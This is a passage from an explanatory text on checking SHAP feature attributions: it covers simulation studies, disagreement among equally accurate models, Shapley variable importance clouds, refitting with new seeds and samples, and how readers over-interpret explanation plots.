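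Sometimes the analyst learns that a straight line is enough. In Levy and O'Malley's diabetes data, for example, plain regression already matched the random forest on held-out data. SHAP plots add detail about individual features. If the curve for missed payments rises by about 0.7 at each step, and replacing the straight line with a spline does not improve the held-out score, the lender has some evidence that a fifth missed payment matters about as much as the first.

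### Comparing SHAP with a known truth

Researchers can check whether attributions are correct only when they know the true relationships, which usually means simulating the data. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, generated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows, varying the number of features, their correlation, and the numbers of squared and product terms. They fitted several kinds of model to each dataset and explained the best one with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single prediction.

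To test direction, they changed one feature slightly and checked whether its SHAP value and the true outcome moved the same way. For LIME, they used the sign of the feature's coefficient. To test strength, they ranked the features by average importance in the fitted model and in the true formula, then correlated the two rankings.

Both methods did well on average, and SHAP was better than LIME at recovering the direction of effects. But for some datasets the correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true one was only about 0.5. Explanations were more reliable when the model was more accurate, with SHAP's direction score rising by about 0.10 for every 5 percentage points of accuracy, but even an accurate model's explanations could be badly wrong. Correlation between features reduced the quality of the explanations the most.

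Some of the direction errors would probably occur even with a perfect model, because, as shown earlier, a feature's SHAP value can rise while the outcome falls if the feature interacts with another.

Wang and colleagues advise using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. In one of their examples, a study of restaurants used SHAP to find features that might affect survival, then estimated the effects with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose. Refitting a regression on new rows follows the same advice, although it tests only whether an association is real.

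They also found that disagreement among good models is a warning sign that a SHAP ranking may be wrong. For each dataset, they took the ten best models, all within 3 percentage points of each other in accuracy, and measured how well their SHAP rankings agreed. Datasets with more agreement also had rankings closer to the truth, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was only 0.33 for the direction of effects, so agreement is a much better check on rankings than on directions.

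### Equally accurate models that credit different features

In one of those datasets, which had 20 features, some of the ten models ranked a feature first while others ranked it as low as 11th. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call model multiplicity or the Rashomon effect. The SHAP values of one boosted model are therefore one of several possible accounts of the data.

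Later studies found more disagreement between types of model than within them. Balfaqih and Arief retrained each of their models 20 times on different splits and compared the five features with the highest mean absolute SHAP. They measured overlap as for the lasso's gene lists. It averaged 0.80 between two boosting runs and 0.44 between different types of model, which is about the overlap of two lists of five that share three features. The destination country counted more in the logistic regression and the smaller neural networks, while the quantity, price, weight and value of the goods counted more in the tree models and the largest network.

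Each model did depend on the features ranked highest by SHAP, so the disagreement did not come from inaccurate SHAP values. Replacing a model's top five features with their averages changed its predicted probabilities by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 5 points for five random features.

In the Alzheimer's data, all three models ranked the dementia rating first but differed on the features after it. An analyst can therefore be more confident in the top feature than in the fourth.

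*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares models' SHAP values on 24 datasets, the largest such comparison. It used only rows for which four tree models and a logistic regression all predicted the same class. The rank correlation of SHAP values averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the regression. For income predictions on census data, the features with the largest SHAP values were marital status, relationship and occupation in XGBoost, and education, sex and age in the regression.

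These models were less alike than they seem, since two models that both predict "high income" may give probabilities of 55% and 95%. XGBoost was also more accurate overall, at 82.7% compared with 79.2% for the regression. Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to interactions, but curved effects, such as the U-shaped effect of BMI, must matter too.

This kind of disagreement points to terms that may be missing from the regression. After adding those terms as new columns, the analyst can recompute the regression's SHAP values, summing the values for columns that come from the same feature. If the new terms are the right ones, the two models should agree more closely.

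### The Shapley variable importance cloud

A more systematic check is to measure importance across many good models. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) introduced the idea of collecting the importance values of every model whose loss is below a threshold. Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, developed a version based on Shapley values. A model f qualifies if

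loss(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × loss(f*)

where f* is the best model and ε is usually 5%. For logistic regression, the method works like this:

1. Fit the best regression.
2. Draw random sets of coefficients around the best ones, and discard any set whose loss is too high. Keep about 350.
3. For each remaining model, compute each feature's Shapley share of the reduction in loss on held-out rows.
4. Combine the 350 results as if each came from a separate study, which gives every feature an average importance and a 95% interval for a new model of the same quality.

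The paper applied this to 7,214 criminal records, using six yes/no features to predict reoffending within two years. Prior and juvenile offences were clearly the most important features, while the interval for the importance of race included zero. Good models of reoffending therefore do not generally need race, although a single model might use it.

In a second example, which predicted death in intensive care from 21 features, creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) ranked 13th on average but was among the top seven in 19 of the 350 models. A hospital that trusts its creatinine measurements more than its other tests could choose one of those 19 and lose little accuracy. An analyst who looked only at the best model would not know about this option.

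The cloud covers only models of the chosen form. If every regression in it fits a straight line for BMI, all 350 will miss a U-shaped effect, and BMI will look unimportant, with a narrow interval. It therefore makes sense to build the cloud after adding the new terms. Ning, Liu and Liu (2022), in *Shapley variable importance cloud for machine learning models*, extended the method to other kinds of model using mean absolute SHAP, and demonstrated it on a neural network. They acknowledge that the extended method takes longer than explaining one model.

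### Refitting with new seeds and samples

A quicker check is to fit the boosted model 20 or so times and compare the SHAP results. Changing only the random seed may not be enough. When Thackshanaramana did this with XGBoost on a fixed split, the SHAP rankings were identical every time, presumably because the default settings use every row and column for every tree, so the seed has no effect.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared 50 models fitted to the same training data, with each tree using a random 80% of the rows. The order of 23% of the feature pairs was unstable, rising to 37% when the train/test split also changed with each seed. The analyst should therefore draw a new sample of rows for each refit, as when checking the stability of regression terms.

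Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, suggest one reason why the rankings change. They argue that if an early tree happens to split on one of several correlated features, the residuals it leaves make later trees slightly more likely to split on the same feature, which then builds up more than its share of credit. In their simulation of five equally important correlated features, the leading feature's share of the credit grew as they added trees to a single boosted model, so training one larger model is a poor remedy. The share stayed flat when they averaged the SHAP values of separately trained models with the same total number of trees.

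In one study, the usual method of explaining the single best model scored 0.38 on a breast cancer dataset for how well rankings agreed between repeated runs. Averaging SHAP values over models with different seeds raised the score to 0.86. The study's full method, which also varies the settings and limits the columns each tree can use, reached 0.93, so most of the gain came from refitting with different seeds and averaging.

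A steadier ranking can still be wrong. When Wang and colleagues averaged SHAP values over ten accurate models, the direction scores improved but the worst failures remained. If every model uses the same leaked feature, averaging will only make the analyst more confident in it.

### How people read the plots

Kaur and colleagues (2020) pointed out that data scientists can trust interpretability tools too much. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a survey in which a large proportion of data scientists tended to over-trust explanations, especially those from widely used tools. It adds that people who have spent a long time building a model are more inclined to accept an explanation that fits what they already believe. Analysts can guard against this by writing down the expected shape of each curve before opening the plots, and by testing expected patterns as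 strictly as surprising ones.

Later studies suggest that people can read a plot correctly and still infer too much from it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people online about four types of explanation, including feature importance. They tested whether people could distinguish what an explanation conveyed from what it left open. They warn that easy-to-understand explanations invite over-interpretation.

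*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) reports more encouraging results for SHAP. Participants who felt confident using SHAP also tended to answer questions about the model correctly, though there were only nine of them. With LIME, confident experts often answered faster and scored lower than people who took more time. Six SHAP users said its information about misclassified cases had confused them further.

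Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5% treated explanations of the model as evidence about the data, for instance by writing that a feature with positive SHAP values has a positive effect on the outcome. In leading journals, the figure was 16%.

### Testing a pattern before believing it

Suppose the SHAP plot shows a jump in default risk when a loan exceeds four times income. The analyst can test it in four ways:

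1. Refit the boosted model on new samples of rows, and fit another type of model, such as an EBM. The jump should appear in nearly all of them, at about the same place.
2. Plot the raw default rate on either side of the cut-off. If 6% of 1,000 loans just below it defaulted and 9% of 1,000 just above it, the difference of 3 points has a standard error of about 1.2, so it is unlikely to be chance if the analyst chose the cut-off using other loans. A correlated feature can hide or create such a difference, so it helps to repeat the plot within groups of similar borrowers.
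3. Add the column to the regression and see whether it improves predictions on rows that played no part in finding the jump.
4. Ask someone who knows how the lender recorded the data whether a rule, a form or a change of software could explain it.

A bump that the trees fitted by chance will usually fail one of the first three tests. The debt-collection calls would pass all three, because a leak produces a strong, stable pattern in every sample from the same records. The analyst would discover the leak only by asking when the lender makes the calls.
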